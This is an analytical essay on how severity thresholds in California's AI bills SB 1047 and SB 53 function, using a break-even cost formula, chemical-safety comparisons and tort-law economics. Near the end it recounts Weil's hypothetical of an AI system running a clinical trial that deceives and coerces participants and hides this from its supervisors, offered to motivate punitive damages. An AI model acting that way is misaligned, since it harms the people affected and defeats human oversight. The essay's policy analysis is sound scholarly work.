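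Some summaries also misstate how the listed kinds of incident fit into the definition. The Wharton business school's summary, *Developments in Accountable AI*, puts the casualty and dollar figures in one item of a list and expert-level help with weapons in another, as though either were enough, but the statute requires both. If they were alternatives, a model that helped someone make a weapon capable of injuring three people would pose a catastrophic risk, and halving the fifty-person figure would not change how the law treats weapons. The figure would matter only for harms outside the list, such as those from a chatbot's bad medical advice, which the actual definition excludes. Goodwin's summary describes the casualties and the single incident correctly, but it introduces the listed kinds with "such as", which makes a closed list look like a set of examples.

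In September 2025 Vox published an explanation of SB 53, partly preserved in QOSHE's *What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (2025). It correctly described the bill as a transparency measure and defined catastrophic risk as more than fifty casualties or over $1 billion in damages. It then added that the courts would have to work out how to determine fault, which sounds as though a judge would decide whether the developer was to blame for a disaster above that threshold. SB 53 provides for no such trial, since its penalties are for breaches of procedure.

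The remark has a more charitable reading. A catastrophic risk is one to which a model would "materially contribute", and a court might have to interpret those words when deciding whether a framework had left something out. Courts would also consider fault if victims sued for negligence under other law, but they would do so whether a disaster had five casualties or fifty-one. A reader who took the remark at face value would think the fifty-person figure determined when victims could sue, and would judge it as a liability floor. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* avoided this problem by introducing the definition in a passage on what developers must disclose.

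### Who thought the numbers were wrong?

Commentators often repeated these figures, but few argued for different ones. The clearest complaints came from writers on incident reporting, such as Arnold and Llerena, who thought fifty casualties was far too high a threshold. On safety plans, neither the industry groups that opposed SB 53 nor Anthropic, which supported it, seems to have asked for a different number. On liability and release, opponents of SB 1047 criticized almost everything except the $500 million threshold.

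Andreessen Horowitz complained about "arbitrary and shifting" thresholds, but it meant the computing and cost thresholds that determined which models the bill covered. It argued that the $100 million cost threshold did not protect startups, because many of them had raised more than that from investors. Even if this was right, raising the severity threshold from $500 million to $5 billion would not have exempted any startups. Fortune (2024) reported Meta's complaint that the bill relied on standards that did not exist and would fragment regulation between states. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, pointed to draft federal guidance and to promises the companies had already made, and argued that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act. Meta's complaint still had some merit, because a company cannot easily show that it took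 reasonable care when experts disagree about what care requires, but that uncertainty would have been the same at any severity threshold.

Andrew Ng, a founder of the research group Google Brain, opposed the bill, along with the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. According to Fortune (2024), opponents found the bill's language too vague and objected to its focus on AI models themselves. The second objection would apply to any law that places duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever number it used to define catastrophe.

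Some disputes that seem to be about one bill were about different versions of it. In an early draft of SB 1047, the $500 million figure helped decide who qualified for a "limited duty exemption". A commentary published by both LawAI, a legal research institute, and Lawfare explains that a developer could certify its model as exempt if it could reasonably exclude the possibility of certain hazardous capabilities, including help with cyberattacks or crimes that do at least $500 million of damage. Otherwise it had to follow the bill's safety rules. A lower figure would have made the exemption harder to get. The commentary supports the bill but objects that a developer would not be in violation if it relied on a reasonable mistake about its model. It argues that holding developers liable for the harm their systems cause would be better. Lowering the figure would not have met this objection, since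 a developer can make a reasonable mistake about a $50 million attack too.

The introduction to a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* described the same early draft as requiring developers both to certify that their models lacked hazardous capabilities and to adopt a long list of safeguards. This description presents an optional exemption as a requirement for everyone. If certification had been compulsory, the $500 million figure would have mattered enormously, because a developer that could not rule out that much damage could not have trained its model. The California State Assembly's privacy committee proposed removing the exemption in 2024, and the final bill did not include it, so early critics' arguments about the exemption do not apply to the final bill.

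Supporters could also mislead. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the bill did very little, given how fierce the debate was. His *In Support of SB 1047* presented it mainly as a set of duties to notify the state, write a safety plan and protect whistleblowers. That description would fit SB 53 reasonably well, but it omits SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, where a low threshold would have done the most harm. Wiener's August letter also described the bill modestly, as a duty to test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps to reduce the danger. It was still more accurate than his July letter, because it connected catastrophe to the precautions rather than to the right to sue.

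At least three objections still hold when the bill is read correctly, and also depend on the severity threshold. One concerns open models, which anyone can download and modify. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024) predicted that the bill would gradually kill the most advanced open models by making developers responsible for major crimes that other people committed. This overstates developers' liability, because they would have been responsible only for their own violations. But once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot restore safeguards that users remove, and Brookings reported that removing them took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. A court might therefore have judged an open release unreasonable where it would have accepted a closed one. A lower threshold would have exposed more open models to that risk.

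Another objection is that a severity threshold counts a model's harms and ignores its benefits. *My takes on SB 1047*, an online commentary, replies that society does not let people cause mass casualties just because the rest of their work is useful. This reply is persuasive for mass casualties but much less so for moderate losses, because society lets shipping companies and chemical plants run some risk of a $50 million accident in return for what they provide. The reply is therefore weaker when the threshold is lower, at least where the threshold helps decide whether a company may release its product.

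The third comes from Andreessen Horowitz and counts against the view that a low threshold in a disclosure duty does almost no harm. Under the version of SB 1047 the firm discussed, company officers had to describe, under penalty of perjury, the critical harms their model might cause. The firm expected lawyers to recommend listing every conceivable danger, however unlikely, until the list was useless to readers. It cited research by Joost Impink and colleagues (2021) on financial reporting, which found that beyond a certain point more disclosure is associated with worse decisions by analysts. Legislators later removed the threat of perjury, and SB 53 covers only foreseeable and material risks, so the problem is probably smaller than the firm feared, though a lower threshold still gives cautious lawyers more dangers to list.

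Critics of SB 53 instead feared the duties that legislators might add later. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, called the bill more modest than its predecessor but reported that AI companies saw it as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI warned of a "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to the California environmental law that many people blame for slowing housing construction. Legislators could add such duties without changing the fifty-person figure. The FRONTIER Act already uses that figure for emergency suspensions as well as safety plans.

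### Halve the number

A reader can check a claim about one of these figures by finding the clause that uses the number and asking what would happen if the number were halved. The number usually appears only once, in a definition, so the reader has to search the law for the defined term, such as "critical harm" or "catastrophic risk", and see which duties, powers and penalties depend on it.

The answer to the second step shows which function the number serves. If halving the number lets people sue over smaller disasters, the number is a liability floor. If halving it makes companies write about more scenarios, the number belongs to a planning duty. If halving it makes some models unlawful to release, the number is part of a prohibition. If halving it means a report is due at the twenty-sixth casualty instead of the fifty-first, the number is a reporting trigger. One number can serve several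 of these functions, and the reader then needs a separate answer for each clause.

The test shows the mistake in Vox's account of SB 1047. Suppose a developer broke the rules and the breach led to a $300 million disaster. If Vox had been right, the developer would have had no liability under the $500 million threshold, and halving the threshold to $250 million would have let the state sue. Under the enrolled bill, the attorney general could already have sued with the threshold at $500 million, because the penalty clause did not use the term "critical harm".

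California cut SB 53's casualty figure from 100 to 50, so a developer's safety plan now has to cover a chemical attack that seriously injures seventy people. But the change didn't affect the victims' right to sue the developer if such an attack happens.

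## Why should the cost of a duty change where the line is drawn?

The halving test shows what a number does in a law, but choosing the number requires comparing the cost of a duty with the harm it prevents. A duty that takes a developer a few days' work can be worthwhile even if the disaster it guards against is fairly small, while one that keeps a useful product off the market has to prevent much more harm. The claim that low thresholds suit plans and reports better than bans and lawsuits rests on this reasoning, and simple algebra shows what it assumes.

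### The break-even severity

Suppose that each year there is a probability p that a developer's model contributes to a disaster costing s dollars. The expected harm is p × s, so a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion disaster has an expected harm of $10 million a year. A legal duty costs C dollars a year for each risk it covers. It reduces the expected harm by a fraction r, either because the disaster becomes less likely or because it does less damage. The duty therefore prevents r × p × s dollars of expected harm a year, and it is worth having when

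r × p × s > C

Dividing both sides by r × p gives the break-even severity, s*:

s* = C / (r × p)

The duty saves more than it costs only if the disaster would be more severe than s*. A legislature that knew C, r and p, and found them the same for every risk, would therefore set its severity threshold at s*. The cost should include losses to customers and the public as well as to the developer, since people who would have benefited from a model also lose when its release is delayed.

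Comparing dollars with casualties requires a value for preventing a death. Economists estimate this value from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. That is close to the figures U.S. federal agencies have used recently. Anterola and colleagues point to the Department of Transportation's figure as a way to convert between the casualty and dollar parts of SB 53's threshold.

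The table applies the formula to four imaginary duties, assuming a probability of 1 percent a year and $13 million per life. The costs, the reductions in harm and the probability are all invented, so the results only illustrate how the formula behaves, not where any real threshold should be.

| Duty | Yearly cost per risk (C) | Reduction in expected harm (r) | Break-even severity | Equivalent in lives |
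|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | $50,000 | 1% | $500 million | 38 |
| Planning that changes very little | $50,000 | 0.1% | $5 billion | 385 |
| Release restriction | $5 million | 10% | $5 billion | 385 |
| Release restriction that removes most of the risk | $5 million | 90% | $556 million | 43 |

The planning duty in the first row and the release restriction in the third fit the claim well. The restriction costs a hundred times as much and prevents ten times as much harm, so its break-even severity is ten times higher. With these inputs, a threshold of fifty deaths would be slightly too high for the planning duty and much too low for the restriction.

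SB 53's casualty threshold, however, includes injuries as well as deaths. On the Department of Transportation's scale, an injury graded "serious" counts for about a tenth of a death. At $13 million per death, fifty-one deaths would be valued at $663 million and fifty-one serious injuries at about $70 million. Both incidents would exceed the fifty-person threshold, but only the first would exceed the break-even severity for planning. The mix of deaths and injuries can therefore matter more than whether the threshold is fifty or a hundred.

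### A cheap duty that achieves nothing

The second row of the table shows the main difficulty with the claim. The planning duty is still cheap there, but it reduces expected harm by only 0.1 percent, so its break-even severity rises to $5 billion, the same as for the release restriction, which costs a hundred times more. The right threshold therefore depends on C/r, the cost of a duty divided by the fraction of harm it prevents. A low cost justifies a low threshold only if the duty's effect is not proportionately smaller.

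With the other inputs unchanged, a planning duty would have to reduce expected harm by at least 0.77 percent to justify a threshold of fifty deaths. A company that copied its competitors' plan and carried on as before might not achieve even that seemingly modest reduction.

The fourth row shows the opposite case. Heavy duties often cost more because they prevent more harm, and a ban on releasing a dangerous model could prevent most of the misuse that would have followed. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, a restriction that leaves 1.5 percent of the exposure that public access would create removes 98.5 percent of the added harm. They caution that the calculation only indicates the reduction a company would need and does not establish that any existing safeguards achieve it. But if a restriction that cost $5 million did remove 90 percent of the risk, it would justify a threshold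 of around forty-three lives, close to the figure for planning.

This does not justify a low threshold for real release restrictions, because withholding a frontier model probably costs far more than $5 million. If it cost $50 million a year, the break-even severity would be about $5.6 billion, or 427 lives, even if the restriction reduced harm by 90 percent. A restriction also withholds the model from defenders, who could have used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anterola and colleagues left such benefits out of their main estimate for cyberattacks. When they assumed that defensive uses would cancel 75 percent of the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, their estimate of the total fell from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Counting these benefits lowers r, which raises the break-even severity.

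The same ratio casts doubt on an argument about SB 53's history, that it was sensible for California to cut the casualty figure from 100 to 50 because it also made the bill less burdensome. That follows if only the cost of the duties matters. But California also removed the independent audit, which costs money and may also be what makes a company take its own plan seriously. If removing audits halved both the cost and the effect of the duty, the break-even severity would stay the same. If it halved the cost but reduced the effect by more than half, the casualty figure should have gone up.

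### What "material" and "unreasonable" do

The examples so far give every disaster the same probability, but very large disasters are usually less likely than smaller ones. A 1 percent chance of losing $500 million and a 0.1 percent chance of losing $5 billion both have an expected harm of $5 million a year. A planning duty that costs $50,000 a year and prevents 1 percent of the harm breaks even on either risk, yet a severity threshold of $1 billion would cover only the second.

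An ideal law would therefore cover a risk whenever its expected harm, p × s, exceeded C/r. With the invented inputs, it would require planning for any risk with an expected harm above $5 million a year, and restrict releases above $50 million. Nobody can estimate these amounts well enough to put them in a statute. A severity threshold is a substitute for the expected-harm test, and it works best when a second test excludes risks too unlikely to matter.

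Both Californian bills have such a test. SB 53 covers only a risk that is "foreseeable and material", and SB 1047's ban on release applied only to an "unreasonable" risk. If a $600 million disaster had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, its expected harm would be $600 a year, and $50,000 of planning would be a waste. The word "material" lets a developer leave out such remote scenarios.

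The word "unreasonable" probably gives courts more room than "material" to adjust for the severity of a harm. A judge deciding whether a risk was unreasonable would naturally accept a higher probability of a smaller loss, and might also consider the model's benefits. A low severity threshold in SB 1047 would then have done less damage than the table suggests, because the court could still have approved a release when the harm was small and the benefits were large. "Material" less obviously allows a judge to consider benefits, but a mistake about what is material usually leads only to some extra writing.

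So the case for a higher threshold in a release ban depends partly on how far developers can rely on the word "unreasonable". A developer has to decide whether to release a model before any court rules, and a cautious one might withhold a model that a judge would have allowed. With a higher threshold, the developer can ignore a range of smaller harms without guessing how a judge would weigh them. Without that uncertainty, the threshold would add little if courts applied "unreasonable" well.

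### Does disclosure reduce harm?

Some critics of disclosure laws think r is often zero. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred disclosure requirements, and reviewed the research on whether such rules work. They concluded that the rules regularly fail to inform people or improve their decisions. They argued that when a disclosure rule fails to achieve its purpose, "it cannot be justified even if its cost is small". In the formula, the break-even severity rises without limit as r approaches zero, so if r is zero, no threshold is high enough to make the duty worthwhile.

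They also doubted that disclosure is cheap. Johns Hopkins Hospital spent $114,528 setting up a programme to comply with a federal law on telling patients about advance directives, which record the treatment a person would want if too ill to decide. It then had continuing costs for staff, training and copying. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that mandated disclosure does not work, cannot be fixed and can do more harm than good.

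Most of this evidence concerns ordinary people, such as borrowers, patients and criminal suspects, making unfamiliar decisions. In one study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 on wanting information about their treatment but 33 on wanting to make the decision themselves. By contrast, researchers, journalists, officials and rival companies can study a safety plan under SB 53 as part of their work, and the plan does not have to help a ChatGPT user choose a chatbot.

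Ben-Shahar and Schneider anticipated a version of this reply and doubted that a few expert readers could protect everyone else. One reason was that a business can offer better terms to customers who read the contract and worse terms to the rest. That can hardly happen with a safeguard against biological weapons, since a company can't protect only the people who read its plan. Another reason was that experts can often get the information without a law. This objection is stronger against SB 53, because several leading AI companies published safety policies before California required them to. The law still matters because a company can now owe a penalty for breaking its published promises, but that effect comes from enforcement rather than from readers.

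Other scholars think the critics generalize too much. *Defending Disclosure*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book in The Regulatory Review, objects that they overlook many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. The most cautious conclusion for AI safety is that publication alone has an uncertain and possibly very small effect. A defence of a low threshold should therefore rely more on what the company must do than on what it must publish.

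### Do required plans work?

The evidence on planning duties is more encouraging. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) studied laws that make companies analyse their own hazards and write plans to control them. They argued that such laws make sense when companies differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all and regulators can't easily measure the results. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. Developers know their models better than officials do, and a regulator can't wait for a series of catastrophes to learn which developers' precautions work.

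In the late 1990s the U.S. Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify where food could become contaminated, set a limit for each of those points and keep records. Salmonella then fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Federal regulators introduced planning rules to prevent chemical accidents between 1987 and 1997, and damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent over the same period.

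If planning for AI risks reduced expected harm by even 10 percent, the planning duty in the table would break even at $50 million, or about four lives, and SB 53's threshold would be far too high. But the figures on planning's effects compare outcomes before and after, without a control group, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge. The chemical figures are especially weak because the first planning rule dates from 1992, halfway through the ten-year period. Massachusetts credited its planning law with part of an 87 percent fall in toxic emissions, but many other New England states without comparable programmes also saw falls larger than the national average.

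Compliance was also poor. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 had not completed their hazard analyses. The sample may not have been representative, but the result shows how easily a company can have a plan without having done the thinking behind it. Coglianese and Lazer warn that some firms will treat planning as a formality. They also point out that a company can most easily hide a hazard when only its own experts could have found it.

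Coglianese and Nash reached a similarly mixed view in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They found that planning strategies can produce good results, but thought the results unlikely to be significant or reliable enough for society to depend mainly on these strategies.

Meat plants also had government inspectors on site, whereas SB 53 gives California no inspectors to place inside AI companies, which suggests a smaller effect. But the chemical rules covered tens of thousands of sites, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a few competent officials could read every plan. Counting disasters won't settle the question, because if the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year and planning reduces it by a hundredth, the expected number of catastrophes in a century falls only from 1 to 0.99.

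The evidence is therefore consistent with values of r that would put the planning threshold well below fifty lives or several hundred above it. Fifty could still be right, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as the result of a calculation.

### What do these duties cost?

There seems to be no public estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer for each risk it has to consider. The nearest figure comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation. Its paper *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* estimated that complying with the RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. That estimate came from asking several language models to read the act and estimate the hours, and it was for a version that the legislature later made less demanding.

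At an assumed $150 an hour, that is about $160,000 to $420,000. If a company's plan covered ten catastrophic scenarios, each would cost about $16,000 to $42,000 on average, a little less than the $50,000 in the table. But this average overstates the cost of lowering the threshold, because a company has to appoint someone to run the programme, learn the filing rules and write about its internal governance whether the law's figure is fifty or five hundred. Lowering the figure adds only the cost of considering the extra scenarios, which could be a few thousand dollars if the company just has to write about them, and far more if it decides to run a new experiment.

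Another AEI paper, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, gives a reason to distrust all such numbers, calling compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". For one of California's privacy rules, the official estimate was 120 hours in the first year, while Claude and Grok projected 400 to 580. ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours included the official figure, so the language models' projections did not consistently show that officials had been too optimistic. None of these figures is a record of the time a company actually spent.

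It is much clearer that SB 53 costs less than SB 1047 would have. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the policy organization Future of Privacy Forum, describes SB 53 as the narrower bill with reduced obligations. SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases would probably have cost more than any of its other duties. The claim is therefore well supported on C, but there is far less evidence about r.

Bommasani and colleagues add that disclosure is cheap when companies already produce the information for their own use. This is a good reason to expect a low cost, but it also implies a small effect. If a developer already tests whether its models can help someone make nerve agents, requiring it to publish a summary costs little and may not prevent any attacks. The law can do the most good at companies that would not otherwise produce the information, and those companies would have to pay more to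 comply.

### Matching the threshold to the aim

California's working group gave legislators general advice that seems to support the claim. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the obligations a government imposes should be proportionate to the risk, and that thresholds should by default "align with the regulatory intent". For example, a law meant to protect startups can exempt companies with few employees, and a law meant to prevent the misuse of a dangerous capability can cover models that perform well on tests of that capability.

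This advice concerns which companies and models a law should cover, not how many casualties make a catastrophe, and the working group took no position on any particular bill. Applying the advice to the fifty-person figure is an extension, though a natural one. Getting early warnings and stopping dangerous releases are different aims, and there is no reason to expect one number to serve both.

The working group's practical criteria are harder for a casualty threshold to meet. Bommasani and colleagues recommend asking when a quantity becomes known, how easily people can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. The number of casualties becomes known only after an incident. Before that, the developer has to forecast it, and outsiders often lack the information to check the forecast. Training compute is known earlier and is easier to measure and check, but it is a poor guide to danger.

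They also cite an AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and many concluded that they were not. A developer could similarly keep a scenario out of its safety plan by estimating that it would injure forty people, too few to meet the threshold. This is a reason to set a planning threshold somewhat below the break-even severity, so that a company would leave out a very large disaster only if its estimate were badly wrong or dishonest.

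The group's advice on incident reports suggests a way to avoid depending on a single threshold. A law could require more supporting documents for more severe incidents. In the formula, the cost of the duty would then start small and rise with the severity of the harm, so a mistake about the threshold would matter less.

### Would a low line stretch safety staff too thin?

The calculation so far treats each risk separately, which assumes that a company can always hire another person to consider another scenario. Critics of a low threshold can object that people who understand both AI models and, say, virology are scarce. If the law makes them write about disasters with sixty casualties, they have less time for disasters that could kill millions.

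Suppose an analyst is working on a $10 billion risk with a probability of 1 percent a year, and her planning reduces the expected harm by 1 percent, which saves $1 million a year. The law now makes her plan for a $600 million risk with the same probability. That work costs $50,000 and saves $60,000, so it seems worthwhile. But if it distracts her and she reduces the larger risk by only 0.9 percent, expected harm from that risk rises by $100,000. The total cost of covering the smaller risk is then $150,000, and the break-even severity rises from $500 million to $1.5 billion, or about 115 lives.

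The objection is sound in principle, but it applies only weakly to SB 53. The act does not require a developer to spend equal time on every scenario, so the analyst could cover the smaller one in a paragraph. A safeguard designed for the larger disaster will often prevent the smaller one too, though this is less true of cyberattacks than of biological or chemical weapons.

Spending more money is a less convincing answer. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue and can easily afford another salary, but if only a few hundred people can do the work, anyone it hires will probably come from another company.

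The same problem can arise among officials. Coglianese and Lazer report that staff at two of the Agriculture Department's largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the food plants' plans, so many plants were following plans that nobody in government had evaluated. California is unlikely to have such a backlog because there are so few frontier developers. But a longer plan takes longer to read, and an official could miss an important weakness among pages on minor risks. The staffing objection would be much stronger against a law that required a separate test, audit or official approval for each risk, because a company could not then cover the smaller risks in a paragraph.

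### Chlorine and ammonia

Chemical safety law is one way to test whether legislators set different thresholds for different duties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. In the following years, the United States introduced several rules on dangerous chemicals, each with its own list of quantities. The table gives the amounts in the Code of Federal Regulations for chlorine and anhydrous ammonia (ammonia without water).

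| Duty | What the quantity measures | Chlorine | Anhydrous ammonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the authorities of a release | Amount released within 24 hours | 10 pounds | 100 pounds |
| Take part in local emergency planning | Amount at the site | 100 pounds | 500 pounds |
| Run a safety programme to protect workers | Amount in a process | 1,500 pounds | 10,000 pounds |
| Run an accident-prevention programme to protect the public | Amount in a process | 2,500 pounds | 10,000 pounds |

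At first sight, this fits the claim. Reporting a leak takes a telephone call and a written follow-up, and the quantity that triggers the duty is tiny. Emergency planning requires a plant to name a contact and give information to a local committee, which writes the plan. The accident-prevention programme requires much more work. A plant has to estimate the effects of its worst plausible release, and most plants must also analyse their equipment, train their staff and audit themselves.

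The comparison between reporting and planning is of limited use, because the reporting quantity measures what escapes and the planning quantity measures what the plant holds. A plant can't release more chlorine than it has, and most leaks involve only part of the stock, so the reporting quantity would probably be lower even if both duties cost the same. The comparison between emergency planning and accident prevention is fairer, since both quantities measure what is on the premises. The quantity for the public accident-prevention programme is 25 times the planning quantity for chlorine and 20 times for ammonia.

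The chlorine rules are good evidence that a legal system can set several thresholds for one danger without confusion. A water-treatment plant with 500 pounds of chlorine takes part in emergency planning but does not have to run either of the more demanding programmes. California could likewise have set one threshold for safety plans and another for incident reports.

The chlorine thresholds are weaker evidence that the cost of each duty determined its line. For the public accident-prevention programme, the Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider properties such as toxicity and volatility, and how much of a substance could cause death or injury. The Act did not list the programme's cost as a factor, though regulators may have considered it. Cost also explains little of the difference between 1,500 and 2,500 pounds of chlorine, because the two programmes require much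 the same work. The 1,500-pound threshold protects workers, who may be standing beside the tank, while the 2,500-pound threshold protects people beyond the fence. That difference fits the working group's advice about aims better than it fits the formula.

The European Union's Seveso III directive has two tiers of duties. A site with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine or 50 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes of chlorine or 200 tonnes of ammonia, it must also produce a detailed safety report and an emergency plan. The heavier duties again start at a higher quantity, but the upper threshold is only two and a half times the lower one for chlorine and four times for ammonia.

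The European thresholds are also much higher than the American ones. Ten tonnes is about 22,000 pounds, nearly nine times the amount of chlorine at which the American accident-prevention programme begins. The directive adds up everything at a site, while the American rule applies to each process separately. That makes the gap more surprising, because counting the whole site already brings in more plants. Two careful regulators can evidently agree that heavier duties deserve higher thresholds and still set them far apart.

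These thresholds are amounts of a chemical, not numbers of casualties. Regulators did the difficult work of translating harm into quantities, so an operator can weigh a tank of chlorine today and an inspector can check the result. An AI developer subject to a casualty threshold has to imagine an attack and guess how many people it would hurt. The closest AI equivalent to a chemical quantity would be a test of what a model can do, with stricter duties for models that score higher.

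The directive uses quantities to decide which plants must prepare, but it uses casualties to decide which accidents Europe should learn from. The casualty threshold is very low. A member state must report a major accident to the European Commission if it killed one person or put six people on the site in hospital for at least 24 hours.

The US Clean Air Act contains an exception to this pattern. It imposes a general duty on anyone who handles extremely hazardous substances to identify the hazards, run a safe facility and limit the consequences of a release. This duty is demanding, yet it has no minimum quantity, which suggests that a heavier duty does not always need a higher threshold.

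The formula explains why it may not have. It assumes that covering a risk costs a fixed amount, which is roughly true of a programme with required analyses and audits. But the cost of running a safe facility depends on the danger. A shop with one cylinder of chlorine can secure it to the wall and train two employees, while a factory with a hundred tonnes needs engineers. Suppose the cost is always a share k of the expected harm, so that C = k × p × s. The duty is then worthwhile when

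r × p × s > k × p × s

and dividing both sides by p × s leaves r > k. The severity has dropped out, so a small hazard justifies a small precaution just as a large hazard justifies a large one. Reasonable care in negligence law is also meant to vary with the danger, so a duty of that kind may not need a severity threshold, however heavy it becomes for the largest risks.

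## Does liability need a minimum size of harm?

Ordinary negligence law has no severity threshold. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to hurt people or damage property. If a developer carelessly releases a model and one person breaks an arm as a result, that person can sue for the hospital bill.

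Courts routinely hear lawsuits over a few thousand dollars. A $500 million minimum would be enormous by comparison, and a minimum of fifty casualties would bar suits by almost everyone an AI model might injure. The claim that a low threshold is especially risky when it grounds liability therefore seems backwards.

Negligence law limits lawsuits in other ways. A victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that the injury was foreseeable. When someone else has misused the model, the outcome of a lawsuit is hard to predict. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have let people sue manufacturers for failing to guard against misuse, while others have shielded gun makers from such suits. These requirements protect a careful developer however many people were hurt.

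Defenders of the claim can reasonably reply that AI safety statutes usually add burdens to ordinary tort law. SB 1047 would have added a ban on dangerous releases, a civil penalty and, for the worst conduct, punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Suppose a developer can prevent a loss of $20 million that is otherwise certain to happen. If it has to compensate the victims in full, it has a reason to spend up to $20 million on prevention. Adding a $10 million penalty raises that to $30 million, which is more than the loss itself. A release ban also takes the model away from people who would have used it harmlessly. Where a severity threshold determines when these burdens apply, a lower threshold extends them to more cases.

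The reply supports caution about bans and penalties that come on top of compensation, but it does not justify turning away a victim who only wants the hospital bill paid.

### When a company can't pay

The economist Steven Shavell developed the main economic argument about the limits of liability in papers from 1984 and 1986. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes will consider that harm when deciding how much to spend on safety. But it can't pay more than it owns. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, an even larger one costs its owners nothing extra, so liability gives them too little reason to prevent it.

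If a developer is worth $5 billion and its model has a 1 percent chance each year of contributing to a $50 billion disaster, the expected harm is $500 million a year. Even if a court held the developer responsible for the whole disaster, the victims could recover at most $5 billion, so the developer's expected loss is only $50 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm.

Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the disaster at a cost of $100 million a year. It would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, the safeguard would save the developer only $25 million a year, because the developer would still be liable if the disaster happened anyway. A developer that looked only at its own finances would not buy it.

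Negligence law does slightly better here. If the safeguard is all that reasonable care requires, a developer that buys it owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so buying it removes the whole $50 million of expected liability. The developer would therefore pay up to $50 million for the safeguard, compared with up to $25 million under strict liability, but it would still refuse to pay $100 million.

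Van der Merwe and colleagues make the same point about AI companies, and add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair. They conclude that rules that apply before harm occurs are also needed. Shavell's comparison of liability with regulation was more even. Regulation has the advantage when a company couldn't pay for the harm or might never be sued, and liability has the advantage when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, all of which are true of frontier AI.

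A civil penalty that applies only after a disaster doesn't solve the problem, because a bankrupt company can't pay the penalty either. A release ban can work, since officials or courts can enforce it while the company still has money to lose. This supports using bans against harms larger than developers could pay for, and so supports a high threshold. The $500 million threshold in SB 1047 was not especially high by this measure, since the developer in the example could pay it ten times over and the largest AI companies are worth far more than $5 billion. No fixed figure will match what every developer can pay.

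### A hundred losses of $10 million

A liability floor would remove liability for smaller harms, where it works best because developers can pay in full. Suppose a statute barred all claims for harms below $500 million, including ordinary negligence claims. The $5 billion developer would pay nothing for those harms and would pay in full only for harms between $500 million and $5 billion. Above $5 billion, the share it paid would shrink as the harm grew.

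If a developer's model contributed to a hundred separate incidents that each did $10 million of damage, the total would be $1 billion. The developer could afford to compensate every victim, but it would owe nothing because no incident would reach the liability floor. It would owe the full amount for a single $1 billion disaster. If $50 million of extra testing would have prevented half of the hundred incidents, it would have saved the public $500 million without reducing the developer's liability. The developer might even prefer a design that caused frequent moderate losses to a safer one with a small chance of a single large loss.

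Adding up all the harm from one model would solve the problem in this example, but then the first victims could not know whether they had a claim until enough other people had been hurt.

Some liability laws set a minimum size of harm, but it is far lower and usually comes with another source of compensation. Under New York's no-fault car insurance, for instance, an injured motorist can generally sue another driver for pain and suffering only if the injury is "serious", but insurance pays the medical bills regardless of fault. This keeps minor disputes out of court without leaving people to pay for their own treatment. Without such insurance, a minimum for AI harms would shift losses below it from the developer to the victims.

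Even without a floor, developers may not pay for all the moderate harm they cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it. If only twenty of the hundred victims in the example sued successfully, the developer would pay $200 million for $1 billion of harm. A state penalty could make up some of the difference, though an attorney general would still have to find the cases the victims missed. The objection to adding penalties to ordinary damages is therefore weaker when many victims can't sue.

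### Charging developers for near misses

Small harms can also show that a much larger disaster was possible. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil assumes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He wants courts to make developers pay for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that is running a clinical trial. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. At the trial of their lawsuit, the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

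0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Weil would add that $2 billion to the award as punitive damages. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, which is 200 times as much.

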